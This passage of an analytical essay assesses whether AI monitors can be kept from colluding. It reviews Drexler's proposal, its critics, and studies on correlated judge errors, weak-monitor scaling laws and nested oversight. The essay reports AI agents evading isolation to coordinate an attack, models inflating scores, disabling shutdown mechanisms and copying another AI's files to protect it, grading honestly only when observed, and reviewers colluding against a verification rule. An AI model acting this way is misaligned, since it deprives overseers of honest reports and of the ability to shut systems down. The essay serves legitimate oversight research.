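The engineer needs a stronger claim, that people can build a design such that C(S) is false for every S that fits it. The claim has to cover every such S because nobody has verified the AIs' goals, so the design must work for whatever goals training produces. A counterexample does count against this claim if it fits the design. If copies would collude, that rules out a design that uses copies as separate critics, but not one that uses no copies.

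Drexler argues for the stronger claim, since he treats every component as a possible colluder. But his conditions only make collusion harder, and he doesn't estimate how much harder. He says only that preventing collusion "seems both possible and practical". His argument is a good reason not to dismiss the approach, but it is far from enough to justify relying on it.

Drexler thinks that dismissing his proposal would take something like a theorem. Adam Jermyn, who raised several objections to the 2022 version, found this standard unhelpful because people have to choose which approaches to pursue, and so need to know how likely each one is to work. Drexler agreed that they should weigh such considerations, but added that checks between AIs complement efforts to make each AI more trustworthy and don't compete with them. *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* preserves part of this exchange.

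Drexler also considers a worst case in which superintelligences deduce from very little information that others like them exist, and all reason their way to cooperation. He replies that they would also deduce that very different systems exist, working as critics and judges, and would see that collusion is risky. This is a fair correction, because an AI that can infer the existence of potential partners can also infer that other systems might report it. But it would conclude that collusion is risky only if that is true, so the reply still relies on the six conditions.

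### Christiano on unstated assumptions

Drexler cites *On heterogeneous objectives*, an earlier essay in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2015) wrote that "the implicit argument for the robustness of collusion makes a lot of implicit assumptions". Christiano said he might be able to judge these assumptions if somebody spelled them out, but nobody had. The assumptions in the FairBot proofs are explicit, but real AIs don't meet them.

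An example from Christiano shows how hard collusion is to rule out. Each of two agents can steal a cookie every day, which is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent interferes, it gains 1 and the thief loses 2. Each does better by stopping the other, which should deter both from stealing unless they can cooperate. If each can commit to interfering only if the other does, both will steal. Without commitments, they can reach the same result by retaliating on later days against any interference. Even if they meet only once, they might manage it by talking, reading each other's reasoning or simulating each other. Christiano blocks these routes one by one but admits that there may be more.

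He is optimistic mainly because of how training works. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly makes small changes to a model to improve its score on the latest examples. For simple enough problems, a theorem guarantees that over many rounds the model scores about as well as any fixed alternative would have on the same examples. An agent that let the other steal would score worse than one that interfered, so training would push it to interfere, even though both would be better off with a deal.

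The theorem applies to convex problems, where small improvements always lead towards the best solution, but training a modern AI isn't a convex problem. Christiano notes that training might therefore produce a model that is itself a planner and colludes for its own reasons. He is also optimistic only about AIs that aim at an immediate objective. He says that people who combine agents with conflicting long-term goals shouldn't count on anything except a compromise between those goals. An agent that developers train on whether it reaches a distant result after hours of work seems closer to the case he warns about.

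### Objections and replies

Jermyn's most serious objection was that copies of a system are reasonably likely to collude, since each can expect the others to choose as it does. He knew of no way to prevent this. Drexler answered that, for some purposes, designers should count all the copies as a single source of information. He also suggested keeping copies from exchanging messages, so that they can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared knowledge, and denying them a shared clock, so that they can't time their actions together. His other suggestion was to save a copy's state and rerun it many times with different inputs, which makes lying riskier. These measures seem useful against a plot that the copies form while working. They do less if every copy was disposed to approve flaws from the start, though the reruns might reveal that disposition.

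Jermyn also doubted that people could restrict communication between models that meet over the internet, where he expected most of the economic value to be. Drexler conceded that one of his six mechanisms might fail for some channels. The objection is weaker for a company that uses AI critics to review its own code, because it could keep them off the internet.

Drexler made a similar concession when Jermyn pointed out that language models learn from a large part of all the text ever written and so share most of their knowledge. People can still withhold particular facts, such as who else is reviewing the code. But models that have read the same game theory and the same stories about AIs working together may well find the same conventions obvious. Shared knowledge would then weaken diversity as a safeguard, as well as limits on what the models know.

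Finally, Jermyn bet that one large model would do better than a combination of smaller models with diverse training. Drexler accepted that some tasks call for large models. But only a few developers build the most capable models, which limits the number of distinct critics available. If five developers each supplied one model, and all copies of a model decided alike, a thousand critics would make only five separate decisions. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of leading to a report, the critics would expose a plot 41% of the time.

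David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who favours mathematical guarantees, finds it convincing that people could make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and a large ensemble. For an unconstrained game between two players, such as debate, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the AIs become superintelligent. Drexler's conditions suggest why, since a debater has only one partner to predict, sees everything that partner says, and can speak freely over many turns. The debaters' opposed roles and their ability to expose each other still help prevent collusion, but most of the other conditions favour it. The original arrangement, in which B alone reviews A's code, has the same weakness.

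### Evidence from simulated markets

Experiments with AI pricing agents come close to testing several of the conditions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, set prices against each other over many rounds. Two similar agents that aimed for long-run profit ended up with prices 22% above the competitive level.

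| Agents in the market | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar, patient agents | 22% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |

Adding agents broke up the collusion, but only from the fourth agent on. Prices were highest with three. Differences in goals and information also reduced collusion, as Drexler would predict. A difference in model size had almost no effect. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, so unequal ability may even help AIs coordinate.

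Memory and visibility seem to matter as well. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that set a price every round and saw an unsummarised record of recent rounds, including their rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, working from summaries, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Because the two kinds of agent differed in several ways, the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most. Hiding prices from only one agent wasn't always enough to keep prices competitive. When one agent could see its rival's prices and the other couldn't, the first could set a high price and the second learned to stay a little below it, with both prices above cost.

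Pricing is an imperfect stand-in for oversight. Collusion should be harder among critics without memory, because they can't punish each other in a later round the way sellers can punish a price cut. On the other hand, these agents were far from superhuman. Customers also benefit if a price rise is only made smaller, whereas a harmful flaw in the payment software is either caught or missed.

### How people deployed AIs by 2026

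Drexler expected designers to choose conditions that impede collusion, because those conditions have other advantages. Developers have often done the opposite, since running many copies of one model is cheap and convenient. The forum exchange *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* points out that all the copies of ChatGPT are identical, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Drexler's. Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. But he noted that developers can make copies of a model differ through further training and instructions, and that they don't have to give models a lasting memory or let them communicate.

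Companies have commercial reasons to give agents lasting memory and access to the company's other systems, because each makes an agent more useful. Bichler and colleagues describe ready-made designs for shop agents that connect to the catalogue, stock records, pricing system and marketing campaigns. Agents that use the same systems can see traces of each other's work, which gives them more ways to communicate and more chances to observe each other. Some of Drexler's critics add that a single agent can act faster than a committee of proposers, critics and human choosers, and that speed matters in war and business.

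The Hugging Face attack shows how far a large group of agents can be from meeting Drexler's conditions. Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found an illicit way to communicate and formed large teams. Drexler takes for granted control over what information reaches each AI, and that control failed with systems well short of superintelligence. The attack also went ahead even though some 500 of the agents stayed out of it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents delegated work to each other and seemed to treat each other as peers. One wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning and stalled for a while, and then the others apparently persuaded it to try an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

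Even the investigation departed from Drexler's advice to use different systems as critics, because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part.

This weakens Drexler's claim that designers will naturally build systems that resist collusion, though it doesn't refute his design, which calls for question-answering systems in opposed roles. A company that wanted such a system would have to give up some convenience, keep its critics properly isolated, and find critics whose decisions are independent.

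## Whether different models fail and collude independently

The simplest way to look for independent critics is to use models from different developers. Because these models are trained differently, one may catch a flaw that another misses. Researchers have tested this idea on several hundred models. Most tests are about honest mistakes, but a few newer ones are about whether models cover for each other.

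### What a second monitor adds

Say two monitors check A's code, and each misses a share p of the harmful flaws. A statistic called φ (phi) measures how far their misses coincide. It is 0 if the monitors miss flaws independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share of flaws that both miss is

p² + φp(1 − p).

If two monitors each miss a fraction p of flaws, and their misses have correlation φ, then both miss a fraction p² + φp(1 − p). The first term is the overlap if they fail independently, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. When p is 10%, both monitors miss 1% of flaws if they fail independently and 6.4% if φ is 0.6.

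The same formula gives the share of the first monitor's misses that the second one catches, which is (1 − φ)(1 − p).

| Each monitor misses | φ | Both miss | Second monitor catches, of the first one's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 2% | 0 | 0.04% | 98% |
| 2% | 0.6 | 1.2% | 39% |

At a φ of 0.6, the second monitor lets through more than 60% of what the first one missed, and that share barely changes if both monitors get much better.

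### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from more than 350 models to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, the average was 60%, while choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models with no obvious connection. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated relationship, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

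These figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they aren't values of φ. A monitor that only approves or rejects can be wrong about a flaw only by approving it, so the engineer needs to know how often two monitors make that mistake together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven model families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. The average φ between two models was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By a standard formula, a panel of k models is worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, so nine models at 0.39 are worth about 2.2. At that φ, adding more models can't raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

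Some of those errors may not be real errors, because people often disagree about such sentences and a model that gives a reasonable minority's answer is counted as wrong. Kohli checked whether the models failed together just because the same items were hard for all of them. Difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

The newest models' errors seem to overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, were each right 91–93% of the time, with an average φ of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The two-monitor formula gives about 7.4 for models that err 8% of the time, so the figures are consistent. On a second set of questions, about safety, φ was 0.60.

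Pairing models from different developers made almost no difference in this study. Among six leading models, pairs from different developers had an average φ of 0.42, while pairs of Google's Gemini models had 0.40. Changing the kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, from two vendors and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. Two products are too few to show whether this holds for decision models in general.

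### When the judge shares the mistake

Overlapping errors also affect how one model grades another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity for this purpose. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

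For example, take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on about 65.3%. If they agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.39. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar even if they choose different answers.

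Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade other models' written answers to hard exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since a better model is more often right and also more similar to a good judge. But with accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% to the Llama model's 51%).

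A judge can show this favouritism without any motive, because it is likely to accept a mistake that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when their judges marked shared mistakes as correct and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

### Whether better models become more alike

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models agree more on their errors, even after allowing for developer and architecture.

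For the newest models, some of the apparent convergence could come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong on that item together. Suppose that two judges each choose the worse of two answers 4% of the time, independently, and that 4% of the keys are wrong. Their measured φ would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong keys and found it was small, but they used weaker judges that were wrong more than a third of the time, and a few bad keys hardly matter at that error rate. They also warn that biased labels could distort their estimates. A φ of 0.56 between models that are right 92% of the time is therefore less certain than it looks. Wrong keys are less of a concern for Goel and colleagues' results, since many of the models they studied were wrong on a large share of the questions.

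Even if the convergence is real, a pair of better monitors may still miss fewer flaws. If two monitors each miss 10% of flaws and their misses have a correlation (φ) of 0.2, both miss 2.8% of flaws. If they improve until each misses 2%, both miss only 1.2%, even if φ rises to 0.6.

That is true only of accidental flaws, because a system trying to get a flaw through doesn't choose it at random. If A is similar to both monitors, it may be able to predict what they overlook and pick a flaw from the 1.2% that both miss. It would then succeed every time, however low the average miss rate. A more capable A would presumably be better at finding such flaws, though none of these studies tested a model that was trying to find them.

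A low measured correlation can be misleading too. In one test, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer keys so that the errors fell mostly on judges who tended to favour an answer for its position. As they changed more keys, the majority vote became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. By the standard formula, the panel seemed to have improved from the equivalent of 3.4 independent votes to 6.

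### Models that protect other models

A monitor might also see a problem and soften its report to protect the model it is watching.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) put eight leading models in situations where doing their assigned job would get another AI shut down. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the tests took place at a fictional company, where one model evaluated another's work or looked after the other model's files. Nobody told the model to protect the other one. It learned from company records or a memory summary how well the two had worked together.

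All eight models sometimes protected the other AI. Some inflated its scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold, and some disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other AI's files to a different server. In some cases a model graded honestly only when it believed people were watching. Rates varied greatly with the model and the situation. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied another AI's files in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and call the shutdown unethical. An open refusal damages oversight much less, because the engineer knows she has no verdict. Models also protected AIs they had a bad working history with, though less often.

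The study got a lot of press. AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety* reported that the journal *Science* published it on 2 April 2026, which seems to be a mistake. Kahn had covered it a day earlier as a paper posted online, and the International Conference on Machine Learning lists it among its papers.

An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, reran the main tests on five of the models. Most effects went in the same direction, but their sizes were less stable. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different numbers when they repeated their test of it. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. The 99.7% is therefore best read as a sign of how far the behaviour can go in one set-up.

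The replication also tested whether the models were loyal to AIs in particular, by replacing the AI under review with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. Across four models, the protection was about as strong for the human as for the AI, which counts against the idea that the models side with machines against people. It also suggests that buying the monitor from another developer wouldn't prevent the problem. A model that protects a human colleague seems unlikely to deny an AI the same protection because another company made it, though none of these results compares AIs from the same developer with AIs from different ones.

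Critics doubt that "protection" is the right word. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, who expects models trained on human writing to imitate human protectiveness, and Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who thinks the models are "just doing weird things". Others suspect that the models recognised an artificial test. Potter replied that the name describes the outcome and implies no motive. The outcome is what matters to someone who relies on the monitor's report, but the motive affects how a model would behave in other situations. A model that imitates a kind colleague might be lenient towards an AI that faces deletion and still report a harmful flaw in payment software.

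In these tests, the model's context also included the consequences of its verdict. Drexler's advice to give each critic only the information it needs for its task would help here, since a monitor with no information about the shutdown can't slant its verdict to prevent it.

The evidence on how ability affects this behaviour is mixed. In the Qwen3.5 family, the replication found that larger models protected others less, although the decline wasn't steady. Larger models may have absorbed their safety training better. They may also be better at noticing when they are being tested, in which case the lower rates wouldn't show that they are safer. More time spent reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect others more and GPT-5.2 protect them less.

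### Reviewers who learn to ignore a rule

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) ran the first of the experiments closest to mutual code review. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that they found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models, and uses their set-up to study what happens after collusion.

In Cahyono's experiment, two agents each check a piece of code for bugs and then accept or reject the other's work. The rule is that an agent may accept only if it has seen the complete log of the other's work. But the logs run to thousands of characters and the agents can send each other only 200 characters in each of two rounds, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. Agents earn points for verdicts that match whether the work was done properly. The work usually is done properly, so accepting earns more points than rejecting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept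 despite the rule.

New pairs generally followed the rule and rejected each other's summaries at first, but many came to accept them after some rounds with the reward. Cahyono took 45 pairs that had done so, 15 for each of three models, and resumed each pair from the same saved history under different conditions. In nine of the 45, the accepting had started with an explicit agreement in the agents' messages, while in the other 36 the agents had drifted into it without any agreement.

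After the agents learned that they would no longer be rewarded, pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents still colluded in 56% of episodes, pairs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 100% and pairs of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 97%. An unexplained penalty for each improper acceptance had no clear effect. When an audit message explained the violation, the rate fell to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% and 86% for the other two.

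Cahyono then replaced one agent in each pair with a new one that had no memory of the earlier rounds. With the reward off, the newcomer was always the same model as its partner. It never accepted unverified work, so the pair stopped colluding, but the old agent still did so in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward on, collusion usually returned within five episodes, even when the newcomer was a different model.

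| Agent that stayed | Newcomer | Runs in which collusion returned | Same two models, both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

It returned in 69 of 90 runs overall, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new. In four of the six pairings, the difference in how soon it returned could be due to chance. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini newcomers were slower to abandon the rule than DeepSeek ones, so a company could gain something by choosing the stricter model. But the newcomers all learned mainly from the same reward, so using different models did little good.

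Two measures did work. The first was erasing both agents' memories with the reward off, which ended collusion in every pair Cahyono tested. Erasing only part of the memory usually failed. The second was repairing the cause. Once the agents heard that complete logs could now get through, they went back to checking properly and accepted Cahyono's faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

That last result shows that this collusion was mild, since the agents hadn't become willing to pass each other's bad work. An impossible rule had forced them to take a shortcut, and Cahyono calls the start of it a reasonable adaptation. It still fits the definition of collusion used here, because the overseer relied on the agents to check the full log and they jointly stopped doing so. A company could easily create the same situation by accident, for example if its review tool cuts off long logs and its managers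 reward quick approvals.

The remedies may not carry over to worse cases. The cause in this experiment was a character limit, which anyone could remove. If A hides flaws because of its goals, removing the cause means repairing those goals, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Erasing memories does not remove a disposition that training has built into the model. Cahyono also studied only pairs that had colluded fairly quickly, in one kind of task, so the rates may overstate how persistent such behaviour generally is.

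### Dispositions that spread through training data

Two models may be more alike than their names suggest if one learned from the other's output. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes came to favour cats too, though the numbers never mentioned them. If a disposition to approve certain flaws could spread in the same way, people wouldn't find it by reading the training data.

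Researchers dispute how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, ordinary training might not pass on traits this way. A preference for cats is also very different from a plan to deceive an overseer. The finding is mainly a reason to be cautious about monitors trained on the output of the systems they are supposed to watch.

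### What diversity would have to mean for superhuman systems

For ordinary mistakes, a company can measure φ and choose its monitors accordingly. It needs items with known answers, and Hossain and colleagues think that about 100 trusted items are enough to choose between ways of counting the votes. For superhuman work, people would no longer know the answers. If A writes code that no engineer can follow, and two monitors approve it, nobody can tell whether both were right or both missed the same flaw. The company could test the monitors by planting flaws, but only flaws that its own engineers can think of.

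Developers would therefore have to build in independence and couldn't simply check for it afterwards. On the evidence so far, having different developers is a poor guide to whether models are independent. It would help more if the monitors didn't learn from each other's output, kept no shared history, and weren't rewarded for each other's approval. They could also work from different evidence. If one monitor reads the code and another only runs it and tracks where the money goes, a mistake in reading the code won't mislead the second. These measures should reduce shared mistakes at any level of ability, if people can enforce them.

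Using different models does less to prevent collusion between systems that can work out for themselves what the other will do. Diversity may help somewhat with current models. Cahyono cites a study by Aharon and colleagues (2026), who found that models from the same family more often settle on the same choice when they can't communicate. This favors mixed pairs, but the models tested weren't superhuman, so the finding doesn't rule out conventions that any sufficiently capable system would find. Measurements of shared errors can't settle this, because missing a flaw is different from deciding to stay quiet about one.

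The least correlated pairs in Hossain and colleagues' study also differed most in accuracy. Leading models and small, openly available ones had a φ of only 0.07, and were wrong about 11% and 34% of the time respectively. With different error rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), and a mixed pair would be wrong together on about 4.8% of items. Two leading models, with an average φ of 0.44, would be wrong together on about 5.5%. Pairing a leading model with a much worse judge can therefore produce slightly fewer shared errors than pairing it with another leading model, although the worse judge would also object to a great deal of good work. This advantage would disappear if the small model's error rate rose to about 40%, with φ unchanged, which is still better than the 50% expected from a coin toss between two answers.

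## Using weaker, trusted monitors across a growing capability gap

A weak judge is useful because it makes different mistakes from a leading model and because it may be unable to collude. If B is an older model, too weak to scheme, it can't plan a deal with A or work out a convention that A expects it to follow, so the company wouldn't need many critics with independent loyalties.

But B also has to understand what A wrote, and *If Anyone Builds It* warns that a model clever enough to do that may be clever enough to collude. Suppose, for illustration, that the company can choose between three monitors. A monitor reports a flaw only if it notices the flaw and is honest, so we multiply those two probabilities to get the chance of a report.

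| Monitor | Chance it is honest | Notices A's flaw | Reports A's flaw | Notices a more capable A's flaw | Reports that flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 99% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Middling | 80% | 50% | 40% | 15% | 12% |
| Strong | 30% | 90% | 27% | 60% | 18% |

The middling monitor does best against today's A, but the strong monitor, which the company trusts least, does best against a more capable A. Even then, the strong monitor reports fewer than one flaw in five.

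Low ability doesn't guarantee an honest report either. The models that inflated other AIs' scores in the peer-preservation tests needed no long-term plan to do so, and Cahyono's agents drifted into approving unverified work because approval was rewarded. A company would still have to test whether a weak B reports what it sees.

### Rating monitors and the systems they watch

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly a monitor loses its grip as the gap widens. They treated oversight as a game between a monitor and an attacker that tries to get past it, and gave each player an Elo rating, the kind chess players have. If the attacker's rating is d points above the monitor's, the monitor's chance of winning is

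p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

With equal ratings, d is 0 and the chance is 1/2. With a 400-point deficit, it is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. With an 800-point deficit, it is 1/101, or about 1%.

These figures apply directly only to an even game, in which general ability turns into skill at the same rate on both sides. Real checks may favour one side, so Engels and colleagues give each model separate game-specific ratings as a monitor and as an attacker, and relate these to its general ability. Below some minimum ability, a model plays very badly and small improvements don't help. Above it, skill rises linearly with general ability until it levels off, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw and more general ability makes no difference.

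The monitor's chance of winning against a more capable attacker depends heavily on the slope of the line. If the two start evenly matched and the attacker gains 400 points of general ability, an attacker with a slope of 2 gains 800 points in the game, and the monitor's chance drops from 50% to 1%. With a slope of 1/2, the attacker gains 200 points and the monitor still wins 24% of the time. With a slope of 0, the monitor's chance stays at 50%. A check that could survive superhuman ability would therefore be one where extra ability doesn't help the attacker, as with formal proofs.

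The study covered four games:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers, who are the monitors, discuss and vote on which player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate.** The monitor judges which of two opposed debaters is right.
- **Backdoor Code.** The attacker hides a deliberate fault in a working program, and the monitor decides whether the program is clean.
- **Wargames.** An AI and its monitor submit rival plans over five simulated months at a fictional company, and a third model decides whether the AI escaped.

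In three of the games, general ability helped the monitor more than the attacker. More capable debaters were hardly any better at persuading the judge, and neither were more capable AIs in the wargame at escaping. In Backdoor Code, the game most like A's review by B, ability helped the attacker more, because stronger attackers more often produced a program that still worked with the fault in it. Monitors caught these working programs about as often whichever model had written them, so the stronger attackers were no better at hiding their faults.

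That is mildly encouraging, but the attackers in this study were models available by early 2025 that had been told to deceive, and people could often spot the faults themselves.

### Letting each generation check the next

A company can use nested oversight instead of relying on one monitor across the whole capability gap. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next, repeating the hand-over plan for every generation.

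Every step in the chain has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. A monitor needs a large advantage, about 510 Elo points, to win 95% of the time. For the chain to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time, which takes an advantage of about 1,480 points.

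Adding steps makes each one easier, because the gap between neighbours shrinks, but it also adds more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues work out which effect wins. In the simplest case, ability helps monitor and attacker equally, with a slope of 1. Let g be the total gap in general ability and a the monitor's advantage in the game over an equally able attacker. With n equal steps, the chance that they all hold is

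[1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400)]^(−n).

For example, take a gap of 1,200 points and a game that favours the monitor by 400.

| Steps | Each step holds | All steps hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 76% | 19% |
| 10 | 83% | 16% |

Six steps are best here, and they raise the chance of success from 1% to 19%. Without the monitor's advantage, intermediate steps lower the chance of success. If the gap is 400 points and the game is even, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in an even game with equal slopes, and their calculations suggest the same for games that favour the attacker. When the game overwhelmingly favours the monitor, the best number of steps approaches one for roughly every 174 points of the gap.

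They then applied the method to their own games, using the slopes they had measured. At a gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps for each game, they estimated that oversight succeeds 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly better than chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

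These estimates assume that the lines stay straight beyond the range of the data. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, and their models spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. Oversight could do much better than estimated if an attacker's skill levelled off, or much worse if a superhuman attacker found a new kind of trick. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any real system. The method is more useful, because anyone who proposes a chain of monitors can measure the slopes for their own check and see whether intermediate steps would help.

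The chain also assumes, among other things, that winning the game makes the checked model trustworthy. But catching a hidden fault in A's code shows that A should not be trusted, and someone still has to produce a version of A that can safely check its successor.

The multiplication also treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink. If each of the five steps succeeded 95% of the time and a single cause made them all fail together, the whole chain would also succeed 95% of the time. But if each model helps train the next, a bad disposition that the first check misses could be passed on to later models.

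Finally, each monitor has to do its best against the system above it. Engels and colleagues raise the possibility of collusion for debate, where advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but every step in the chain also depends on the monitor not colluding. Every monitor after the first was the untrusted system one step earlier. If it hid its goals well enough to pass, it can now approve a successor that shares them. Under the formula, such a chain has failed, but the company would see a series of clean reports. So nested oversight avoids collusion only at the first step, where the monitor is too weak to scheme.

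### Whether checking is easier than producing

A weak monitor may not need A's ability, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A computer can quickly check that two large primes multiply to give a certain number, but finding those primes from the number alone might be impractical. *The Future of Facts* (2026) calls this difference computational and connects it to the P versus NP problem, which is in effect the question of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no. The difference can also be factual, as when someone can't recall a name but recognises it in a list.

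The advantage of checking answers over producing them can disappear when many answers are correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing one correct answer may then be easier than telling all the correct answers from the incorrect ones. For example, anyone can draw two networks of points and lines with different structures by giving one an extra line. Checking whether two networks that somebody else drew have different structures can be much harder if both have the same number of lines.

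A's payment software is partly of this kind. Many programs would do the job, so A can choose one whose flaw is hard to see. A needs only one flaw that B misses, while B has to rule out every harmful flaw. A dishonest author can therefore have the advantage over the checker, even though the checker has it when the author is honest.

Evidence that checking is easier than solving is strongest for code and puzzles with definite answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems and judged 76–91% of proposed answers correctly. A model that approved every answer would be right about 60–74% of the time, so only accuracy above that shows skill at checking. All five models judged more accurately than they would have by approving everything,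 but each was checking answers from a model of its own strength.

The results were less consistent when a weaker model judged with a critic's help. The critic, a copy of the stronger model, improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings. In one of these, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself but still benefited from a critic based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could solve 62.5%. The critic did not help in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also began to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the answer itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

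Small models also come fairly close to leading ones at checking competition mathematics. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that small, openly available models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones at checking written proofs, but up to 25% less consistent when asked again. With better instructions, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, people had already graded all of these proofs, so the researchers could tell which instructions worked. According to Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, checking olympiad proofs still relies mainly on human experts, which is expensive. *FormalProofBench* (2026) warns that a written proof can hide a missing case or cite a theorem that doesn't exist, and that experts can overlook such errors too, a problem that formal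 proofs avoid.

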